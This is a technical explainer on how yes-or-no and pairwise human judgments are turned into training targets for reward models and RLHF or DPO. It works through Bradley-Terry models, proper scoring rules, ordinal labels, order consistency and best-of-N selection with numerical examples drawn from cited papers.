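# What is lost when coarse human judgments become graded training targets

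## How a yes-or-no judgment becomes a training target

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to continue text from the web. Turning such a model into a useful assistant takes further training, some of it based on people's judgments of the model's answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or reads a single answer and presses thumbs up. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists training on such judgments as one of three kinds that follow the initial phase. In the other two, the model imitates example answers or practices tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

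A coarse label is a human judgment with few possible values, such as better or worse, or pass or fail. Training requires turning these labels into numbers, because a model learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how far its output is from a desired value called the training target. "A is better than B" typically becomes a target of 1. Targets of exactly 0 or 1 are hard targets, and those in between, such as 0.8, are soft targets.

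The person who chose answer A over answer B didn't say how much better it was. After training, the model still scores A above B by a specific amount, and that amount varies from pair to pair. These differences affect how the finished assistant behaves. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that the losing answer may have been nearly as good as the winner. It may also have lost on some quality that nobody wrote down.

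### Four kinds of coarse label

The most common judgments are comparisons. If a rater picks A over B, A gets a 1 and B gets a 0, so the target for "A beats B" is 1. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) stored each judgment as a probability distribution over the two options. They put all of the probability on the chosen option, split it evenly for a tie, and left out pairs that the rater could not compare.

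A rubric breaks the verdict up. It is a list of criteria, usually weighted, and a judge decides separately for each one whether the response meets it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, add up the results like this:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and each w is the weight of that criterion. In one version, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A response that meets an essential and an optional criterion but misses an important one then scores 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. This score combines three yes-or-no verdicts with three weights fixed in advance, so it is less finely grained than it looks. In these experiments, language models wrote the criteria and checked the responses, and human expertise came in mainly through reference answers.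 With only one criterion, the formula reduces to pass or fail. The score is a reward that training tries to increase rather than a value for the model to match, but it is still a graded quantity built from coarse labels. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubric rewards for open-ended questions, whose good answers are too varied to match against an answer key.

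A thumbs up or thumbs down rates a single response without comparing it to another. Thumbs up becomes 1 and thumbs down becomes 0. The simplest way to use these labels is to train a model to predict the probability of approval, and Lambert describes doing the same with solutions that somebody has marked correct or incorrect. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a training method that needs only a mark of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each response. They did so because such marks are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons.

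Rationale masks record which words or regions a person gives as the justification for a label. Suppose a chatbot writes "Take the tablets twice a day with grapefruit juice", and a rater who fails the answer marks the last two words. The mask is a row of seven 0s and two 1s. Dividing by the number of marked words turns it into a distribution with one half on "grapefruit" and one half on "juice", although the rater never said that the two words mattered equally. Training can then pull the model's own distribution of importance over the words towards this one. It can also keep each mark as a separate 0 or 1. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method for reasons in general, in which people compare two clips of behavior and attach reason labels to their choice, and the model learns to predict the choice and the labels together.

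### From a comparison to a loss

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the things people compare have positions on a hidden scale, and that random variation blurs each judgment. Verdicts are mixed when two positions are close and become nearly unanimous as the distance grows, so the share of verdicts favoring one item carries information about that distance. Thurstone assumed the variation was Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve.

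Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version now standard in AI in 1952. They gave each item a positive strength and set the chance that A beats B equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(1) is about 0.73 and σ(3) is about 0.95. Inverting the formula turns a probability p into a difference in scores, ln(p / (1 − p)). The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores leaves it unchanged.

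Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list the assumptions needed to apply this to human raters. Every response has a fixed true value. Each rater perceives that value with a personal bias and always picks the response whose value seems higher to them. The difference between a rater's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution across the population. Under these assumptions, the randomness comes from which person is rating, and each rater can be consistent. Replacing the logistic distribution with a Gaussian gives Thurstone's model. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic form to better fit and mathematical convenience.

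In language model training, the scores come from a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to score each response. It is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together. The reward gap is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt.

What connects the gap to the label is a loss called cross-entropy. For a target t and a predicted probability p, it is

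loss = −t ln(p) − (1 − t) ln(1 − p)

If the label is "A wins", t is 1, the second term vanishes, and the loss is −ln σ(r(A) − r(B)). The loss is 0.69 at a gap of zero, 0.05 at a gap of 2.94, and about 0.002 at a gap of 6. The upward pull on the gap equals the target minus the predicted probability, so it weakens as that probability approaches 1 but never reaches zero. Training on one pair alone with a hard target would therefore keep widening the gap without limit. In practice, gaps stay smaller because other pairs depend on the same parameters and developers stop training early. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the comparison data only once, to avoid overfitting.

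### Two pairs of responses

The running example uses two imaginary pairs of responses. In pair P, 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, and in pair Q, 95% do.

| | Pair P | Pair Q |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer A | 60% | 95% |
| Odds in favor of A | 1.5 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| Bradley-Terry reward gap | ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 | ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 |
| Most likely single label | A wins | A wins |
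| Training target from that label | 1 | 1 |

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a good reward model should score the two responses in Q about seven times as far apart as the two in P. For the same percentages, Thurstone's Gaussian curve gives gaps of 0.25 for P and 1.64 for Q, a ratio of about 6.5. Even with votes from the whole population, the exact size of a gap depends partly on which curve the modeler chose.

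Developers rarely have the whole population's votes. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, note that real preference datasets typically contain a single comparison for any given pair of responses. Suppose one randomly drawn rater judges P, where 60% of the population prefers A, and another judges Q, where 95% does. There is a 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% chance that both choose A, which makes the two records identical. There is a 38% chance that P's label is "B wins" and Q's is "A wins". In the remaining 5% of cases, Q's rater belongs to the minority who prefer B.

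Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of competing chatbots. There the Bradley-Terry model ranked 130 chatbots using more than 1.7 million votes, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 matches on average. In a preference dataset, each response is compared with just one other response, once. The reward model can score it sensibly only by generalizing from other responses with similar features, so anything it learns about the difference between P and Q has to come from other pairs that resemble them.

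### Calibration and proper scoring rules

Calibration, an idea from forecasting, helps describe what a reward model could learn from such data. It means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a reward model gives A a 95% chance of winning in each of 200 pairs. If raters choose A in about 190 of them, the model is calibrated on those pairs, and if they choose A in only 150, it is overconfident.

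Calibration is a fairly weak requirement. If half the pairs in a dataset are like P and half are like Q, a model that assigns 77.5% to every pair is calibrated over the whole set, because A wins 77.5% of the time. But the model has learned nothing about the difference between a contested verdict and a clear one.

A proper scoring rule asks for more. It is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability, and cross-entropy is one. Consider pair P, and average the loss over raters of whom 60% choose A:

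- a prediction of 0.5 costs 0.693;
- a prediction of 0.6 costs 0.673;
- a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.984.

Under cross-entropy, the best prediction for pair P is 0.6, even though every label is 0 or 1. This isn't true of every plausible loss. With absolute error, the expected loss on pair P is 0.48 for a prediction of 0.6 but 0.40 for a prediction of 1, so a model trained that way would minimize its loss by overstating the probability. Cross-entropy is also lower when the model distinguishes the two kinds of pair. In the mixed dataset, the average loss per pair is 0.533 if the model predicts 77.5% throughout, and 0.436 if it predicts 60% and 95% where each is true.

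These are averages over many labels. Much of the disagreement described below depends on whether a model that sees each pair only once can get close to them.

### From scores to a trained assistant

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their systems played Atari games and moved simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to answer the average query. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula and cross-entropy to fit a reward model to these answers, and the model then supplied the reward. They compared its scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. They asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people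 found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and because comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text. For each prompt in its data, a person chose one of four responses. The researchers rescaled the reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, which can change the size of the gaps between scores but not their ratios. Later work applied the method to summarizing and following instructions, and when OpenAI announced ChatGPT in 2022, it said it had trained the model this way.

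The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its usual form it has three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions by imitation. They then collect comparisons of its responses and fit a reward model. Finally they train the language model to write responses that score highly, while holding it near its starting point. The last step maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

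where π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over the model's own responses of ln(π / π_ref), so it grows as the model comes to favor responses that its earlier version would seldom have written. The whole second term is the KL penalty. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. Without the penalty the model could wander off to strange responses on which the reward model's scores mean little.

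*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to this objective. The ideal trained model multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap/β), so the size of the reward gap directly affects what the assistant writes.

Suppose the starting model was equally likely to produce A and B in both pairs. With β = 1 and the correct gaps, the ideal model produces A 60% of the time in pair P and 95% of the time in pair Q, matching the proportions of raters who preferred A. With β = 0.1, it produces A about 98% of the time even in P, and almost always in Q. If the reward model, trained on "A wins" for both pairs, has instead learned a gap of 2 for each, the ideal model with β = 1 produces A 88% of the time in both, which is too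 often for P and not often enough for Q to match the raters.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues derived from the same solution. If the ideal model follows from the rewards, the rewards can also be read off from the model: up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response is β ln(π / π_ref). The constant cancels in a comparison. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives, for a pair that A won,

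loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β ln[π(B) / π_ref(B)] )

DPO trains the language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. When the label is "A wins", each update makes A more probable relative to B, and the update is stronger the more the model's implied rewards favored B. The label is still a target of 1, but training toward it now changes the model's own probabilities of writing each answer.

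### Four views of what the conversion loses

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) treat a binary label as a random draw whose average is the true share of people who prefer one response to the other, so nothing is lost on average. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because choosing good responses doesn't require knowing how far apart they are. Whitfill and Slocum argue that deciding which improvements to make at the expense of others depends on preference strength, meaning how much better one response is than another, and that comparisons alone cannot supply it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the reasons behind a judgment are lost, since a model can learn to pick the right response on faulty grounds.

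## The case that nothing is lost on average

On the statistical view of preference labels, each verdict is a random draw from a graded probability, and training on enough draws recovers that probability. A single vote on pair P can only be 0 or 1, but the average of many votes can approximate a 60–40 split. Opinion polls produce percentages the same way, by counting respondents who each name one candidate.

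### From votes to a reward gap

Write g for the reward gap between A and B in pair P. Six raters in ten produce the label "A wins", which costs −ln σ(g), and the other four produce "B wins", which costs −ln σ(−g). The average loss is

L(g) = −0.6 ln σ(g) − 0.4 ln σ(−g)

and its slope is σ(g) − 0.6. The slope is negative when g is too small and positive when g is too large. It is zero only where σ(g) = 0.6, which is at P's Bradley-Terry gap of 0.41.

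At that gap, each vote for A pulls g up with a strength of 0.4 and each vote for B pulls it down with a strength of 0.6, so 60 votes for A and 40 for B cancel exactly. In pair Q, the pulls balance at a gap of 2.94, where 95 votes each pull up with a strength of 0.05 and 5 votes each pull down with a strength of 0.95. The minority votes keep the gap from growing forever, and their number determines where it stops.

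Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Why distillation helps*, make the general argument for classifiers. Under a proper scoring rule, the expected loss equals a constant plus a measure of the distance between the predicted and true probabilities (the KL divergence, for cross-entropy). A hard label is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true probabilities, though they also call it a "significant reduction in granularity".

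Since most real pairs receive only one vote, the averaging has to happen across pairs. Suppose a hundred pairs resemble P so closely that the reward model has to give them all nearly the same gap. About sixty of the labels will favor the more popular response, so the shared gap will settle near 0.41. A model flexible enough to memorize each pair can instead fit all hundred labels, and its gaps then grow toward plus or minus infinity.

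### The same average at any granularity

Liu and colleagues extend the argument from two grades to any number of grades. Raters might choose from 0, 0.5 (a tie) and 1, for example. The paper assumes only that, for every pair of responses, the average grade across the population equals the share of people who prefer the first response. Liu and colleagues call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. When the only grades are 0 and 1, the assumption reduces to the usual one about binary labels.

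Suppose that 80% of people prefer A. Binary labels average to this share if they are 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Labels on a three-level scale do too if raters give 0.5 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6, because 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Liu and colleagues prove that grades with the right average exist for any scale whose lowest and highest values lie on either side of the true share.

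For a fixed prediction, cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss depends only on the mean grade. If the model predicts 0.8, the average loss with binary labels is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500. With the three-level labels it is 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.4 × 0.916, which is also 0.500. The two scales give equal average losses at every other prediction too, so they lead to the same best model.

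Linearity in the target is not enough to preserve preference strength, however. Liu and colleagues also cover the hinge loss, which penalizes a pair only when its gap falls short of a fixed margin. It is also linear in the target, so coarse and fine grades again agree on average. But for any pair in which a majority prefers A, the expected hinge loss is lowest when the gap equals the margin. With a margin of 2, the value they used in their experiments, P and Q would both end up with a gap of 2. Cross-entropy can give P and Q different gaps because it is also a proper scoring rule.

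### What coarse labels cost

The two scales differ in variance, the average squared distance of a label from the mean. For the pair with 80% support, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 with binary labels and 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06 with three-level labels. In general, if raters use only the grades a and b just below and above the true share p, the variance is (p − a)(b − p). The table applies this formula to three scales, the last with grades at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

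| Share preferring A | Two levels | Three levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (pair P) | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 95% (pair Q) | 0.0475 | 0.0225 | 0.0075 |

The reduction in votes is largest for contested pairs. Separating P's 60% from an even split by two standard errors takes about 96 binary votes but only 16 three-level ones.

A binary label is equivalent to having every rater who would have called a tie flip a coin instead. In the 80% case, the coin flips leave the average unchanged but add 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 to the variance, raising it from 0.06 to 0.16. Liu and colleagues build on this idea to compare Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random noise, across types of label. Lower complexity tightens standard bounds on a model's error on new data. For any scale that meets their condition, the complexity is no higher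 than with binary labels and no lower than with exact probabilities. The same ordering holds for DPO. Because the ordering applies to upper bounds on error, it doesn't guarantee that finer grades will improve any particular model.

The extra variance also affects each training step. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) studies knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" model produces. It proves that hard labels and exact probabilities have the same best solution if the student can represent those probabilities. But when the student reaches the correct gap for P, each hard label still pulls the gap up by 0.4 or down by 0.6, so it keeps fluctuating around the correct value. A target of 0.6 exerts no pull at that point. The correct model also minimizes the loss on any finite dataset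 labeled with exact probabilities, whereas with hard labels an overfitted model often achieves a lower training loss than the correct one.

These benefits depend on having good probabilities. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing depth and used each as a teacher for the same small student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond a depth of 14 their probabilities got worse and their students' accuracy fell. A graded target reduces variance, but a wrong one adds bias that more data will not remove.

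### An experiment with simulated raters

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, which they trained as reward models on about 77,000 pairs of responses. The test required a known "true" preference for every pair, so they took it from a reward model with 27 billion parameters. Its scores implied near-certainty for most pairs, so they divided its reward gaps by 20/3 to represent more disagreement. This lowers the agreement implied by a gap of 6 from 99.8% to 71%. They chose this factor because ratings in two public datasets often show only a slight preference.

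They then either drew labels with two, three or five levels at random from these probabilities, or gave the model the exact probability. The table shows how often the trained models ranked a pair correctly, averaged over five runs. "Familiar" pairs are held-out examples from the same dataset, and "unfamiliar" pairs come from RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

| Labels | Llama, familiar | Llama, unfamiliar | Gemma, familiar | Gemma, unfamiliar |
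|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.933 | 0.767 | 0.937 | 0.824 |
| Three levels | 0.936 | 0.802 | 0.938 | 0.858 |
| Five levels | 0.937 | 0.810 | 0.937 | 0.858 |
| Exact probability | 0.938 | 0.819 | 0.940 | 0.870 |

On familiar pairs, the differences are at most about half a percentage point, similar to the variation between runs. On unfamiliar pairs, exact probabilities add about five points, and most of that gain comes from going from two levels to three. A repeat with Llama and the hinge loss gave a smaller improvement, from 0.758 to 0.780.

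The results fit the theory only loosely. The bounds apply to new pairs from the same source as the training data, where granularity made little difference. The large gains came on a different kind of data, which the bounds do not cover. The setup may also have favored finer labels. Liu and colleagues chose the training settings that worked best with exact probabilities, and they went through the data twice, which gives a model more chance to memorize noisy verdicts.

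The experiment used grades generated to satisfy the paper's own condition, so it measures the harm from variance but not how people grade. For human raters, the paper suggests defining the grades in the instructions, so that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) calls treating grades as probabilities a heuristic, and instead learns the boundaries between grades from the data.

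### Throwing ties away

Developers often discard ties and weak preferences because the standard loss doesn't account for them. Discarding them breaks the condition even if every rater satisfies it. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta collected four levels of preference for Llama 3, then merged the two strongest and discarded the rest.

For the pair that 80% of people prefer one way, the three-level labels are 0.5 or 1, never 0. If developers remove the ties, every remaining label is 1, and the average target rises from 0.8 to 1. The same happens to P, whose three-level labels are ties four times out of five. Removing ties discards the votes that would have kept the gap small, and collecting more data in the same way cannot recover them.

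Liu and colleagues trained on 32,768 pairs with varying proportions of ties. Without ties, the average cross-entropy on held-out pairs was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma. Predicting 50% for every pair would have scored 0.69. Yet the two trained models ranked 92% and 94% of familiar pairs correctly, so their high losses must come from extreme, unwarranted confidence on some pairs. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. The ties affected the size of the gaps between scores far more than their direction, since accuracy on unfamiliar pairs barely changed for Llama and rose from 0.832 to 0.849 for Gemma.

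### When finer grades add noise

Finer grades can also make matters worse. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) assumes that the difference in quality between two items affects only which one wins. Under this assumption, the strength of preference that a rater reports follows a fixed pattern, however large the difference.

For example, suppose 60% of raters prefer A, and every rater is equally likely to say "strongly" or "slightly". A strong preference scores 2 points and a slight one scores 1, with positive scores for A and negative scores for B. The average score is 0.3 with a variance of 2.41. If only the direction counts, the average is 0.2 with a variance of 0.96. Grading increases the noise proportionally more than the average, so it takes about 12% more raters to identify the winner equally reliably. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, counting wins produces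 fewer ranking errors than adding up grades. In their simulations with 40 items, counting wins did better in every case.

Such grades violate Liu and colleagues' condition. On a scale of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, they would average 0.575 instead of 0.6. The assumption behind them is also rather strong. In basketball, Xu and colleagues' example, it would mean that a dominant team's wins are no more lopsided than those of a team barely better than its opponents. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that more detail is always harmless. Extra grades help only if the grades raters choose reflect how strong the preference is.

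### When no set of scores fits the votes

A reward model must give each response a single score, so it can't always match the right probability for every pair, even if each probability can be recovered separately. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds multiply. If people prefer A to B at odds of 1.5 to 1, and B to C at the same odds, the model must predict that they prefer A to C at 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If the real figure is 60% or 90%, no set of scores can reproduce all three probabilities.

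*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) establishes when comparison data meet this requirement. One sufficient condition is that the winning and losing responses to a prompt are drawn independently. The correct score for a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. A response three times as common among winners as among losers scores ln 3 = 1.10, up to a constant. If someone made the winner by editing the loser, the two are not independent, and Bradley-Terry may be the wrong model.

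Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. So even if the data don't fit a Bradley-Terry model, training still has a definite target, which is the Bradley-Terry distribution closest to the true one. Which distribution is closest depends partly on which comparisons the developers collected.

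The closest distribution can be a poor substitute. Suppose A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C easily, and the data contain each pair equally often. The best Bradley-Terry fit then ranks B above A, even though A beats B in the data.

| Comparison | True share | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 39% |
| A over C | 55% | 71% |
| B over C | 95% | 79% |

The fit puts B first, although a majority prefers A to B. Without the comparisons between B and C, it would reproduce the other two shares exactly and put A first. More votes would not fix the original ranking, since the example already assumes unlimited data. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) contains a similar three-way example, in which the fit ranks B above A although people would judge A best on careful reflection.

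Pukdee and colleagues checked their result on synthetic data with 16 items. They trained one set of models on preferences that fit Bradley-Terry, and another on preferences that did not fit it but had the same closest Bradley-Terry fit. With 131,072 comparisons, both sets had learned similar scores. The first set's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and the second set's by 6.6. No amount of data will remove all of the second set's error.

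### How much data it takes

For data that do fit, Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that determine how quickly a reward model learns to rank responses. The first is margin, the size of the true reward gap between two responses. A model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap, so Q leaves far more room for error than P. Their accuracy bound divides the error term by the square of the margin. Q's margin is about seven times P's, so its error term is about fifty times smaller, although the bound is a worst-case guarantee and the real difference may be smaller.

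The second property, connectivity, describes how well the training comparisons determine the scores that matter at test time. If raters compare cooking answers only with each other and coding answers only with each other, adding ten points to every coding answer's score would leave all the training predictions unchanged. The data then cannot determine how the two groups compare, so connectivity is zero. Connectivity rises as comparisons link more of the responses, and the bound on error shrinks in proportion.

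To test the effect of margin, Pukdee and colleagues evenly spaced a set of true scores without changing their order. Models trained on comparisons based on the evenly spaced scores ranked items more accurately, especially when data were scarce. So the size of the gaps between scores affects learning even when models are tested only on the order of items.

They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four. SHP had the highest connectivity to the test data, and the model trained on it reached 78.4% accuracy. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had larger margins than SHP but much lower connectivity, and their models reached 74.0% and 74.8%. UltraFeedback had the largest margins and fairly high connectivity, and its model reached 82.2%. The comparison covers only four datasets, and UltraFeedback had the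 advantage of matching the test data.

When a preference is strong, as in Q, a reward model can reliably identify the better option long before it can estimate precisely how much better it is. With 100 binary votes on each pair, the standard error of the estimated reward gap is about 0.20 for P and 0.46 for Q. Q's error is larger because σ(g) changes little once it is close to 1, which makes the loss curve about five times flatter around Q's correct gap than around P's.

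### Where the randomness comes from

All of this assumes that verdicts on the same pair vary, and that the variation reflects how close the two responses are. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) considers a judge whose verdicts never vary. Developers often generate N responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with another response, either the worst or one chosen at random. If the judge always identifies the better response, the true probability that one response in a pair beats the other is always 0 or 1. No finite score gap then minimizes the loss, so the gaps a model learns depend on what limits its scores.

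A variant with finite gaps draws the losing response separately from the same source. The resulting data fit Bradley-Terry exactly, and the learned scores preserve the judge's ranking, but their spacing depends on N, the number of candidates. If the source can produce very many different responses, Pukdee and colleagues' formula gives a gap of about (N − 1) × ln(0.9/0.5) between a response at the 90th percentile of quality and one at the median. That gap is 0.59 when N is 2 and 4.11 when N is 8, even though the responses and the judge's opinion of them are the same.

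## The case that only the order needs to survive

Picking the best of eight candidates instead of the better of two spreads the learned scores further apart without changing their order. Whether that does any harm depends on how developers use the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model exists to find good responses, so any scores that rank responses correctly will do. On this view, training can distort the size of every reward gap without doing harm.

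### Order consistency

Sun and colleagues call their requirement order consistency. Write r for the true scores and r̂ for the learned ones. The learned scores are order-consistent if, for any two responses A and B with different true scores,

(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0

If a reward model preserves the order of the true scores, some strictly increasing function turns the true scores into the learned ones. For example, true scores of 1, 2 and 3 could become 1, 8 and 27. Sun and colleagues compare reward models to image classifiers, which are often overconfident but remain useful because they usually choose the right category. Bradley-Terry training also fits the preference probabilities, which may be a harder problem than the task requires.

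Nobody observes the true order, only labels that are sometimes wrong. Sun and colleagues prove that if raters make fewer mistakes when the true gap is larger, a model that agrees with nearly all of the labels must rank nearly all pairs correctly. The guarantee requires agreement above 85%, but in the earlier dataset of pairs like P and Q, even a perfect ranking agrees with only 77.5% of the labels.

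If only the order matters, the Bradley-Terry loss is optional. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each comparison into two examples, a winner labeled 1 and a loser labeled 0, and training an ordinary classifier on them. The classifier estimates the probability p that a response beats a random competitor, and ln(p / (1 − p)) becomes the response's score.

Suppose a prompt has three answers, where A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. The Bradley-Terry gaps are 0.41 and 2.94. If each answer is compared with the other two equally often, the classifier's gaps are 0.55 and 3.86. The order is the same, and both gaps are about a third larger.

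### More than 12,000 training runs

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in over 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of human raters, with error rates between 5% and 38%. Each newly trained reward model then chose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the labeling model scored that choice.

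The classifiers generally chose better responses than the Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and their performance fell less as labeling errors increased. Reward models were also better when the labels compared answers to different prompts rather than the same prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so the simulated rater made fewer mistakes comparing them. A person might find such comparisons much harder, for example when judging whether a recipe is better than a piece of code.

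The runs are evidence that the classifier can learn a ranking, but they can't show that score magnitudes are unimportant in training, because choosing the best of 500 responses uses only their order. Sun and colleagues chose this test partly because training a separate language model for every run would have cost too much. *ThoughtProbe* (2025), which uses classifier scores to guide a search through reasoning steps, cautions that replacing reward models with classifiers in later optimization requires further theoretical conditions.

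### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N sampling generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves that choice the same. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

Real reward models make mistakes, which Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure by how often the learned and true scores disagree about which of two typical responses is better. They judge best-of-N by its win rate, the chance that the chosen response beats a random one from the same language model. They prove that if ranking errors are rare and N is well chosen, no other way of selecting from the samples does substantially better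 than best-of-N.

A larger N gives rare errors more chances to be selected. Suppose 1% of responses contain a falsehood and the reward model scores them above all others, but its ranking is otherwise perfect. It still orders 98% of random pairs correctly. Yet it selects a false response 5% of the time with N = 5 and 99% of the time with N = 500.

Sriraman and Block also show that a low rate of ranking errors doesn't guarantee a high average true reward. In the example with N = 5, the 5% of bad choices might be slightly misleading or dangerous, and the win rate is the same in both cases. They reply that if people only ever give comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists.

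### What a KL penalty does with the gaps

Training a language model with a KL penalty also uses the size of the gaps between rewards. In the earlier example with β = 1, the correct gap for pair P gave a 60:40 split between A and B. Doubling all rewards keeps the order but changes the split to 69:31.

A change in the overall scale of the rewards is easy to undo. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the rewards and β by the same positive number leaves the ideal model unchanged. Developers choose β by experiment anyway, so that scale carries little information on its own.

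An uneven distortion is different. The table uses the same three answers as above, but they now start out equally likely. In the last two rows, the gap between A and B has grown to 1.5, while the gap between B and C is still correct.

| Rewards | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gaps (0.41 and 2.94) | 1 | 59% | 39% | 2% |
| Both gaps doubled | 1 | 69% | 31% | 0.1% |
| Both gaps doubled | 2 | 59% | 39% | 2% |
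| Only the A–B gap enlarged | 1 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Only the A–B gap enlarged | 3.7 | 51% | 34% | 15% |

Raising β to 3.7 restores the odds between A and B, but the model then writes C, the answer nearly everyone rejects, 15% of the time. No value of β fixes both problems, because β divides every gap by the same number. The classifier's gaps in the earlier example were both about a third too large, so a larger β would almost correct them. If a model learned the same gap of 2 for both P and Q, as it might, that would be much harder to correct.

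### What a correct order guarantees

In every row of the table, A is more likely than it was before training. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. If the learned rewards rank all responses correctly, the ideal model under a KL penalty has a higher average true reward than the starting model, because probability moves from worse responses to better ones. This is the strongest theoretical support for the order view outside best-of-N, but it doesn't guarantee the largest improvement available for a given amount of change from the starting model.

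Nishimori and colleagues also train with losses that keep the order and deliberately give up the magnitudes. These losses are symmetric, meaning that the loss at a gap g plus the loss at −g is a constant K. If a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random, the average loss becomes

(1 − ε) ℓ(g) + ε ℓ(−g) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(g) + εK

If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, the same rewards still minimize this loss as long as ε is below one half. Cross-entropy lacks this property. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers the share favoring A in pair Q from 95% to 77%, which shrinks the reward gap that minimizes cross-entropy from 2.94 to 1.21.

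One symmetric loss is 1 − σ(g), the absolute error discussed earlier with scoring rules. It rewards overstated probabilities, so the gaps of both P and Q would grow without bound if training never stopped.

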